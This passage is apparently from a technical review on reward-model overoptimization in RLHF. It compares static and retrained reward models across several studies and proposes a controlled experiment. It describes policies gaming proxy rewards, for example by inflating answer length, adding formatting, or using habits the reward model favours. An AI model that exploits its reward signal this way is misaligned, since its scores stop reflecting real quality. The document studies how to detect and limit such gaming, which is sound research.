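The sampling error on the 78% is under one point, but Ye and colleagues give no spread across repeated runs. They also report no run that kept the first preference model, so the effect of refitting it on the lead can't be separated from the effects of fresh samples and a different way of training the policy.

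The number of labels wasn't matched either. According to the method description, the ground-truth model also judged the tournaments, which takes three comparisons for four answers, while the offline baselines used one comparison per prompt.

Their theorem guarantees only that some policy in the sequence comes close to the best possible one. That policy may not be the last, so their algorithm returns whichever policy does best on a validation set.

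### Labels from the policy's own progress

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of a fixed and a refitted reward model in an open pipeline. The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. The reward model was almost certainly Dong and colleagues' model, because the scores reported for the two on RewardBench (a set of test comparisons for reward models) match to the decimal.

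They split about 60,000 prompts into three parts:

1. The policy trained with DPO on the first part, with labels from the original reward model.
2. The old and new policies both answered the second part. Each new answer counted as better than the old one, and the reward model retrained on these pairs, mixed with some that it had labelled itself.
3. The policy trained again on the last part, with labels from the retrained reward model.

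No person or outside model labels the pairs, so the method relies on the policy having really improved in the first step. A filter drops pairs in which the old reward model scored the new answer lower by more than one standard deviation. This removes some bad labels but not the ones that matter most for overoptimization, because an exploit that the old reward model scores highly passes the filter and may end up with an even higher score.

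For the comparison with a fixed reward model, Shi and colleagues ran iterative DPO on all three parts:

| Policy | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 23.1% | 20.6% |
| Fixed reward model, update 1 | 33.6% | 30.3% |
| Fixed reward model, update 2 | 43.4% | 33.3% |
| Fixed reward model, update 3 | 47.2% | 34.7% |
| Mutual-Taught, update 1 | 38.4% | 33.9% |
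| Mutual-Taught, update 2 | 54.1% | 38.4% |

Mutual-Taught finished 6.9 points ahead on AlpacaEval 2 after one fewer policy update. But it was already 4.8 points ahead after the first update, when both runs were still using the original reward model. Mutual-Taught probably gained that early lead by using a higher learning rate and keeping the best of several saved checkpoints.

Comparing the two runs' gains from the first update to the second gives a better estimate of what retraining added. On AlpacaEval 2, Mutual-Taught gained 15.7 points and the fixed run gained 9.8, a difference of 5.9. On Arena-Hard, the difference was 1.5 points, which is smaller than the sampling error on 500 prompts.

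The benefit depended on comparing the new policy with the old one. When the reward model was retrained only on pairs it had labelled itself, the final scores dropped by 6.3 and 3.5 points, to about 47.8% and 34.9%, almost exactly the scores of the run with a fixed reward model.

Shi and colleagues also tested the reward model separately by using each version to label data for a different policy, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which then trained with a single round of DPO. The length-controlled win rate was 42.0% with the original reward model, 45.5% after one retraining and 46.8% after two. Each figure has a sampling error of about 1.8 points, so the gain from the second retraining is within that error. The reward models were retrained on the Llama policy's answers, not Mistral's, so any gain carried over to a different policy and can't be explained by a close match between the training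 data and the current policy.

Reward model accuracy was misleading here too. The reward model's average on RewardBench rose from 84.7% to 87.0%, entirely because its score in the reasoning category rose from 86.4% to 95.7%. The policy's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 75.2% to 70.7% with the retrained reward model and to 69.7% with the fixed one.

In a longer run, Shi and colleagues divided the 40,000 policy prompts into four smaller updates:

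| Update | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Change | Reward model's preference for the new policy over the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.7% | +11.6 | 63.5% |
| 2 | 41.0% | +6.3 | 67.3% |
| 3 | 44.9% | +3.9 | 65.1% |
| 4 | 40.3% | −4.6 | 57.7% |

The gains shrank with each update and then reversed, although the reward model still preferred the fourth policy to the third. Four small updates also did worse than two large ones on the same number of prompts. Shi and colleagues recommend stopping when the reward model's preference falls below 60%, which would have caught this decline, but they chose that threshold in light of the same run. Meta's team for chat characters drew nearly the opposite lesson from its own failure and treats a win rate above 65% as the warning sign.

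### Changing the reward but not the reward model

Baldo and colleagues had little success when they retrained their reward model on examples of bad habits. Their main method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model alone and subtracts penalties from its score:

reward(y) = r(y) − 0.5 × (number of penalized habits in y)

Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores, looks for habits that the reward model seems to favour, and can add one new penalty to a list. A smaller model checks every answer against the list, and a penalty is removed once none of the sampled answers triggers it.

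In the counselling and creative-writing runs, each 200 steps long, the benchmark scores were:

| Reward | Counselling, peak | Counselling, final | Writing, peak | Writing, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

In both tasks, a little over half of the final advantage remains when each run stops at its peak. The penalties also lowered the reward model's score late in training, from 1.00 to 0.92 in counselling and from 12.19 to 10.93 in writing. Meanwhile, the outside benchmark rose, so both changes narrowed the gap.

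The method catches only habits that the language model notices and describes. In counselling, the share of replies starting with "Okay" rose just as it did without penalties, until the list included a penalty that explicitly covered it. Baldo and colleagues still got better results by combining the penalties with their retrained reward model than by training on that model alone.

### What a GPT-4 judge can show

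Most of these pipelines publish win rates against a GPT-4 opponent but no matching proxy scores, so the proxy–gold gap cannot be calculated from their results. The win rates can still measure recovery, as long as GPT-4's verdicts are a fair stand-in for quality. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between 47.2% and 54.1% against the same opponent is about 0.28 points, which means the stronger model would win about 57% of direct comparisons.

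However, the judge isn't independent of the training. OpenAI's models labelled about two thirds of the pairs behind Dong and colleagues' reward model, and the reward model in Mutual-Taught presumably learned from the same pairs. As with the gold model in Wolf and colleagues' study, any taste the labeller and the judge share can raise the score without improving the answers. Dong and colleagues noticed that their iterative policy used more bullet points and bold text, and they attribute much of its higher win rate to this clearer structure. The iterative policy scored within 1.4 points of the offline one on each of six tests with checkable answers, and did worse on two.

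Win rates also depend on details unrelated to the policy. Dong and colleagues' final model scored 31.3% on AlpacaEval 2 with one judge configuration and 37.2% with another. That difference is as large as the one retraining made in Mutual-Taught. They could have raised the score to 44.8%, but only with a significant drop on the academic tests, so they chose their final model partly by having people read its answers.

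Answer length is a particular problem on Arena-Hard, where Dong and colleagues' length penalty lowered the score by 7 points. Mutual-Taught's answers there grew by 24% between its two updates, from 549 to 682, even though its rule for choosing training pairs favoured shorter answers. Some of its gain on that benchmark may be due to this added length.

Preferences shared by the judge and the reward model should push the win rate up during training. A drop in the win rate, like the one in the fourth update of Mutual-Taught, is therefore stronger evidence of overoptimization than a rise is of better answers.

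## Whether the gain comes from fresh samples or from other differences

A policy trained over several rounds of reward model retraining usually beats one trained against a static reward model, but the two runs rarely differ only in which policy wrote the labelled answers. The retrained run often also has more labels, more prompts, more policy training and a better stopping point. Any of these can raise the gold score on its own, and some can hide a benefit from fresh samples.

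### What else changes between the runs

Each round normally adds a batch of labels, so by the fourth round a reward model has trained on several times as many labels as a static one. More labels improve a reward model even when they all concern the SFT policy's answers, so a comparison that ignores the number of labels overstates the benefit of fresh samples. Matching the number can understate the benefit, because a trained policy's answers are closer to each other in quality and people label them less reliably. As a result, 10,000 fresh labels may contain less information than 10,000 early ones.

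New labels often come with new prompts, and a reward model that has seen more kinds of question should score unfamiliar answers better, whichever policy wrote them. Wolf and colleagues removed this difference by reusing the same prompts in every round, so their result may understate what a developer gains by labelling new prompts each time.

The KL penalty can also differ between runs. Suppose each of four rounds starts from the last policy and moves it 25 nats (a distance d = √KL of 5) in the same direction. If the penalty measures distance from the start of the round, it never covers more than 25 nats, though the policy ends 400 nats from the SFT policy. In a static run with the same penalty weight, the penalty would cover all 400. The retrained policy may then be better only because the penalty kept the static one closer to the SFT policy. Restarting from the SFT policy every round removes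 this advantage but also discards the policy's progress from earlier rounds.

Training settings tend to improve over a project, as they did between versions of Llama 2. In controlled experiments, the risk is that the static run is poorly tuned. After their main experiments, Ackermann and colleagues found that ordinary PPO reached a higher gold score with a penalty weight of 0.03 than with the 0.05 they had used, but they kept 0.05. They hadn't tuned the weight for their own method either, so the comparison could be off in either direction.

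The stopping point can matter more than all of these. Comparing both runs at the end of training counts the static run's collapse as a gain for retraining, which is how Hong and colleagues' mathematics policy came out 28 points ahead. Comparing each run at its peak favors the static run, because a developer with no gold score wouldn't know when to stop it. If retraining makes the stopping point less critical, a comparison of peaks misses that benefit.

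### Counting the labels in the four-round experiment

There are two ways to match labels. An experimenter can match the number of pairs that the reward model learns from, or the number that the developer has paid for. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment the two counts come apart:

| Run | Pairs the reward model learned from | Labels collected so far | Pairs written by the SFT policy |
|---|---|---|---|
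| First round | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fourth round, all pairs | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Fourth round, mixed sample | 1,000 | 4,000 | about 250 |
| Fourth round, newest pairs only | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Static, all labels at once (not run) | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

The version that kept all the pairs beat the first round, but it had four times as many labels, so that comparison is weak evidence that fresh samples helped. The other two versions also beat the first round, with no more pairs than it had.

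Those two versions still used 4,000 labels, because the 3,000 older ones shaped the policy that wrote the last batch. A developer who can afford 4,000 labels would want to know whether spreading them over four rounds works better than collecting them all on the SFT policy's answers, and only the missing run in the last row could answer that. Bai and colleagues' equal-size experiment with human labellers has the same weakness.

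The missing static run, with 4,000 labels, might have done far better than the first round, which had only 1,000. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 labels to do much better than chance, and the same threshold showed up in their gold scores.

That is an inference across two quite different set-ups. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models, while Wolf and colleagues started their smaller proxy from a checkpoint already trained to follow instructions. The newest-only version is also evidence against a strict threshold, since its reward model learned from 1,000 pairs and its policy did not deteriorate. Under Aouad and colleagues' square-root-of-log law, the missing run's best gold score would be only about 10% above the first round's. The two estimates differ so much that only running the experiment would help.

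### Refitting the reward model on old labels

Another way to separate the causes is to retrain the reward model without collecting more labels. Three groups have tried this, and any gain they found can't come from extra labels.

Ackermann and colleagues' off-policy correction gives more weight to the original pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. Reweighting can help because a reward model of limited size can't be right about every answer. For example, a reward model might score answers as a linear function of length, while true quality rises up to 150 words and then falls. If most SFT answers are shorter than that, the line that fits them best slopes upwards, however many of them people label. Once the policy writes 200-word answers, the best line for its answers slopes downwards, and giving more weight to the longest original answers will produce that downward slope.

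The correction works only if some old answers resemble the new ones. If the policy has moved 20 nats from the SFT policy, very roughly one in 500 million of the SFT policy's answers is typical of the new policy, and the dataset holds about 557,000. Partly for this reason, Ackermann and colleagues flatten the weights so much that little of the correction remains.

The refitted reward model has therefore learned from the same pairs with almost the same weights. Part of its benefit may come simply from retraining, because two reward models trained on the same pairs can make different random mistakes, and the second won't share every error that the policy has learned to exploit in the first. Refitting the reward model with equal weights would test this, but Ackermann and colleagues report no such run. They did try five settings of the weights with two training stages, and the win rate ranged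 from 70.0% to 74.4% with no clear trend, against 64.4% for ordinary PPO.

Moving the KL penalty's reference point accounted for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained from three stages, measured by the gold model's preferences. The other 4.2 points include any gain from refitting the reward model. Each figure comes from one run, and in the main experiment ordinary PPO had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across three seeds.

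More stages kept helping for a while:

| Stages | Win rate | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary PPO) | 59.7% | – |
| 2 | 68.6% | 8.9 |
| 3 | 71.7% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 74.4% | 2.7 |
| 5 | 74.9% | 0.5 |

This looks much like the diminishing gains in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, though nobody labelled a new answer. The longer runs also trained the policy on more samples, since each stage adds 100,000 and ordinary PPO used 300,000 in total.

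The result doesn't depend on one particular gold model. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, ordinary PPO won 57.0% of comparisons, two stages won 62.9% and three won 70.4%, although the judge still shared the labeller's preferences.

Ackermann and colleagues also tested an earlier method, reward learning on policy, which refits the reward model on fresh answers without a labeller. The current policy writes ten answers to each prompt, and a small model groups those that mean the same thing. If at least four answers fall into one group, an answer from the largest group counts as better than one from any other. Policies trained this way did worse than ordinary PPO in three of the four settings where they ran both. On summaries with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, they won 72.8% of comparisons, while ordinary PPO won 80.5%. The researchers found no public code and wrote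 their own version, which may not perform as well as the method can. Still, fresh answers seem to be of little use when the preference labels on them are unreliable.

### Spreading the scores apart

*MetaRM* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) started from a different problem. As PPO went on, the reward scores of two answers sampled from the policy for the same prompt grew closer together, which meant the reward model was losing its ability to tell the policy's answers apart.

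They measure that ability on k answers s₁ to sₖ to the same prompt:

spread = (2 / k²) Σ σ( |r(sᵢ) − r(sⱼ)| ), summed over all pairs of answers

where σ turns a score difference into a Bradley–Terry probability. Each step of retraining goes like this:

1. Draw answers from the current policy and compute the spread of their scores.
2. Shift the reward model's parameters a little in the direction that widens the spread.
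3. At the shifted parameters, compute the ordinary training gradient on a batch of the original labelled pairs.
4. Go back to the unshifted parameters and apply that gradient.

This makes the reward model learn more from old pairs that also help it separate the new answers, and less from the others. Nobody labels the new answers, and the spread of their scores doesn't depend on which answer scored higher. A reward model that ranked every new answer backwards would have the same spread as one that ranked them correctly, so the model has to learn which answers are better from the old labels.

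Dou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model over several rounds on Anthropic's preference data and on Reddit summaries. Human evaluators, who didn't know which model had written which answer, compared each round's policy with the SFT policy on 100 prompts per task. The table gives wins and losses in per cent, and the rest were ties:

| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
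|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 / 20 | 44 / 17 | 54 / 30 |
| 2 | 63 / 9 | 65 / 8 | 57 / 31 |
| 3 | 72 / 6 | 69 / 2 | 63 / 22 |
| 4 | 68 / 5 | 65 / 12 | 77 / 16 |
| 5 | – | – | 69 / 19 |

GPT-4's verdicts were most favorable in the same rounds. With 100 prompts, a win rate has a sampling error of almost 5 points, so any single decline after the peak could be chance, but the same pattern appeared in all three tasks. The reward was still rising in the fourth round on Anthropic's data, so Dou and colleagues needed outside judges to know when to stop. The reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs was about the same with and without the new method.

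Against ordinary PPO with a static reward model, the evaluators preferred the best round by 58% to 18% on harmlessness, 67% to 5% on helpfulness and 54% to 27% on summaries. These leads are large and required no new labels, but the comparison favours the new method in two ways. Dou and colleagues picked the best round using results on the test prompts. If four rounds were equally good, the luckiest would look about 5 points better than average, and some of that luck would carry over to the comparison with PPO. The baseline also appears to have had one round of PPO, while the new method had three or four. Dou and colleagues report no run that repeated PPO for as many rounds against the original reward model, and Ackermann and colleagues' results suggest that such a run could have closed much of the gap.

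### Hiding the difference between old and new answers

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, used a method called DIAL, which borrows a technique for transferring a model from one kind of data to another. DIAL adds a second output to the reward model, the critic, which learns to tell labelled answers from unlabelled ones using the reward model's internal representation of each answer. The rest of the network keeps learning from the labelled pairs, but also learns to produce representations that the critic can't tell apart. If this succeeds, what the network learned about old, labelled answers should carry over to new, unlabelled ones.

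A bound explains the idea. If K is the most that the score can change per unit of distance between answers, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the two collections (the least total movement that turns one into the other), then

error on new answers ≤ error on old answers + (K / 2) W

The method is designed to shrink both terms on the right, but the distance W contains no information about which answers are good. Wu and Choudhury concede that the network may match the two collections in a way that transfers the wrong idea. This could be serious in RLHF because, if the policy has started producing a bad new kind of answer, a network trained to make it look like the old ones may hide the difference a labeller would have noticed.

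With ten labelled examples from a safety dataset, adding 130,000 unlabelled ones raised the reward model's accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%. The test on a policy that was still training was smaller. Wu and Choudhury trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy with PPO on 227 prompts from XSTest, a set of questions that a model should either answer or refuse. Some only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. After each of 20 passes through the prompts, they sampled one new answer per prompt and adapted the reward model to those answers. The gold measure was whether the policy had correctly complied or refused, and a Llama model judged which of the two it had done.

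The policy with the adapted reward model improved faster and finished higher than the one with a static reward model, both in training and on a held-out set. Wu and Choudhury published the results as curves averaged over three seeds, without figures for the gain. They halved the learning rates every five passes in the DIAL runs but not in the static runs, where they tried the schedule and found no improvement. A reward model given the extra training on the old pairs alone would have been a useful control. *The Flip Side of RLHF*, in which Wang and colleagues retrain a reward model on the policy's own answers, includes such a baseline.

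None of these three projects ran a version with true labels on the fresh answers, so their results don't show how much those labels would have added.

### Equal labels with a 9-billion-parameter policy

Asghari, Chute and colleagues made such a comparison in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (March 2026). They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy at Google DeepMind with up to 200,000 simulated labels. The labeller was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. Unlike the labeller in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, it chose each winner at random with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so its choices on close pairs varied, as people's do.

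They compared four ways of spending the labels:

- **Offline.** All the labels concern the SFT policy's answers. One reward model learns from them, and the policy trains against it.
- **Periodic.** After every 25,600 labels, a new reward model learns from all the labels so far, and a new policy trains against it from the SFT starting point. That policy writes the next batch of answers.
- **Online.** Both models learn a little after every 64 labels and never restart.
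- **Online with exploration.** This works like the online version but also chooses which pair of answers to send to the labeller.

The periodic version is almost the same as Wolf and colleagues' best configuration, but their experiment had no offline version. Asghari and colleagues write that all three alternatives did "much better" than offline training with the same number of labels. This is the clearest evidence that fresh samples help beyond the labels they bring. The periodic and offline versions used the same prompts, with one label each, and their policies started from the same place. Each version's final policy was the checkpoint with the highest win rate on a set of 1,000 prompts, so the offline version didn't lose points for training too long. Another 1,000 prompts were kept for the final evaluation.

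The comparison still has weaknesses. The simulated labeller that supplied the training preferences also judged the final answers, so any bias in its preferences would raise the win rate of versions that learned that bias better. Asghari and colleagues give the win rates as curves and don't report KL distances or the spread between repeated runs. They also developed each version by trial and error, and may have spent more or less effort on the periodic version than on the offline one.

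In the headline result, online training with exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training with 200,000. This result can't measure the effect of retraining in rounds, because the periodic version would still have been collecting its first batch at 20,000 labels. The gain comes from updating both models continuously and from choosing the pairs well.

A tenfold saving in labels may also correspond to a fairly small difference in quality. If Aouad and colleagues' law held here, going from 20,000 to 200,000 offline labels would raise the best gold score by about 11%. Offline training improves so slowly at that stage that a modest gain takes many more labels.

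Asghari and colleagues also project that a million online labels would match a billion offline ones, a thousandfold saving. To get there they fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 (n / a)^(−b)

to the results, where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. The billion is 5,000 times the largest number of labels they used, so the projection mostly depends on whether this formula keeps holding.

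### Why earlier online training collapsed

With earlier online methods, the win rate tended to rise for a number of batches and then "tank", as Asghari and colleagues put it. Returning to a checkpoint from before the fall, or lowering the learning rate to delay it, gave a worse result than their remedy, a small constant they call an affirmative nudge.

In their update, the strength with which training pushes the policy towards answer A, after comparing it with answer B, is

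P(A beats B) − ½ + ε

where the probability comes from the reward model and ε is the nudge. Each pair counts in both orders. If the reward model gives A a 60% chance, the pushes without the nudge are +0.10 for A and −0.10 for B. With an ε of 0.02, a value invented for illustration, they become +0.12 and −0.08. Training now raises the two answers' probabilities more than it lowers them.

Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge prevents the collapse but don't explain why. One possible reason is that lowering an answer's probability shifts that probability to whatever else the policy might write, including unseen text. Their policy samples each word from its five most likely candidates, so the reward model never scores an answer that uses any other word. A steady nudge towards sampled answers would keep probability from moving to that unscored text. Since online training never restarts from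 the SFT policy, any such damage would build up, much as it did in Wolf and colleagues' continuing runs.

Keeping a reward model also mattered. The best method they found for updating the policy directly from the labels, without a reward model, improved somewhat on offline training but fell well short of the online version. With a reward model, the policy can learn from answers that nobody labelled. For every 64 labels, the online version samples 16 answers to each of 128 prompts and trains on up to 256 pairs, four for each label. The offline policy trained on random pairs instead of the best and worst of 16 answers, so fresh labels alone may not explain the difference between the offline and online versions.

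The third ingredient was exploration. The reward model gets 200 extra small networks, which add less than 5% to its parameters. They are paired, one fixed and one trained, to give 100 separate predictions, which disagree where the existing labels leave room for doubt. From the 16 answers to a prompt, the method sends the labeller the pair on which those predictions vary most. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." A label on the first pair would have given the reward model almost no new information. Ordinary retraining labels many such pairs because a trained policy often gives nearly the same answer twice. Experiments that draw their pairs at random may therefore understate how much fresh labels could help.

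### A fair test

Each of these comparisons controls for something that the others leave open. In all five, both policies started from the same SFT policy:

| Comparison | New labels on the current policy's answers | Equal labels in total | Gold scores at equal KL | Judge separate from the labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest pairs only vs. first round | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Off-policy correction vs. PPO | No | Yes | Yes | No |
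| MetaRM vs. PPO | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| DIAL vs. PPO | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Periodic vs. offline | Yes | Yes | No | No |

An experiment with a "yes" in every column would be simple. Both runs would get 40,000 labels on the same prompts. The static run would use them all on the SFT policy's answers, and the retrained run would use 10,000 in each of four rounds. Batches of 10,000 are well above the size at which Gao and colleagues' reward models barely beat chance. If the labeller is a model, it should choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so that close pairs produce noisy labels.

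Both policies should start from the same SFT policy, with the KL penalty measured from it, and train for the same number of steps. If the retrained run restarts from the SFT policy every round, its last round differs from the static run only in the reward model. If it continues from the last policy instead, the experiment needs a control run that goes through the same four stages but refits its reward model only on SFT answers. Without this control, any gain from moving the KL penalty's reference policy would be mistaken for a gain from fresh labels. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiment, the moving reference produced the larger part of the gain.

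Comparing the runs at equal KL is necessary but imperfect. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy add KL distance without affecting either score, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. It would be safer to report the whole curve for both runs, along with each run's peak and its score at a stopping point chosen without using the judge.

The judge should be a group of people or, failing that, a model from a different family than the labeller and both reward models. Scoring the final policies with the labeller as well would take little extra work. If the retrained run's lead is much larger under the labeller than under the independent judge, much of its lead under the labeller comes from learning the labeller's quirks.

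A comparison also has to control small details. In their work on forecasting the effect of reward-model edits, Wang and colleagues trained every reward model with the same settings, random seed and data order, and they set the criteria for their hypotheses before the runs. Each side also needs repeated runs. If runs vary by 2.7 points, as Ackermann and colleagues' PPO runs did, detecting a true difference of 4 points 80% of the time takes about eight runs on each side.

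Judging by Ackermann and colleagues' timings, that is feasible for a policy of 1 billion parameters. PPO took 507 minutes on eight A100 processors, and fitting a reward model took 42. Eight repeats, each with one static round and four retrained ones, would take about 2,900 GPU-hours, almost exactly what Wang and colleagues used for their forecasting experiments. If people did the labelling, the computing would cost less than the labels. Every repeat of the retrained run would need 30,000 fresh labels after the first round, because each repeat produces a different policy with different answers to judge.
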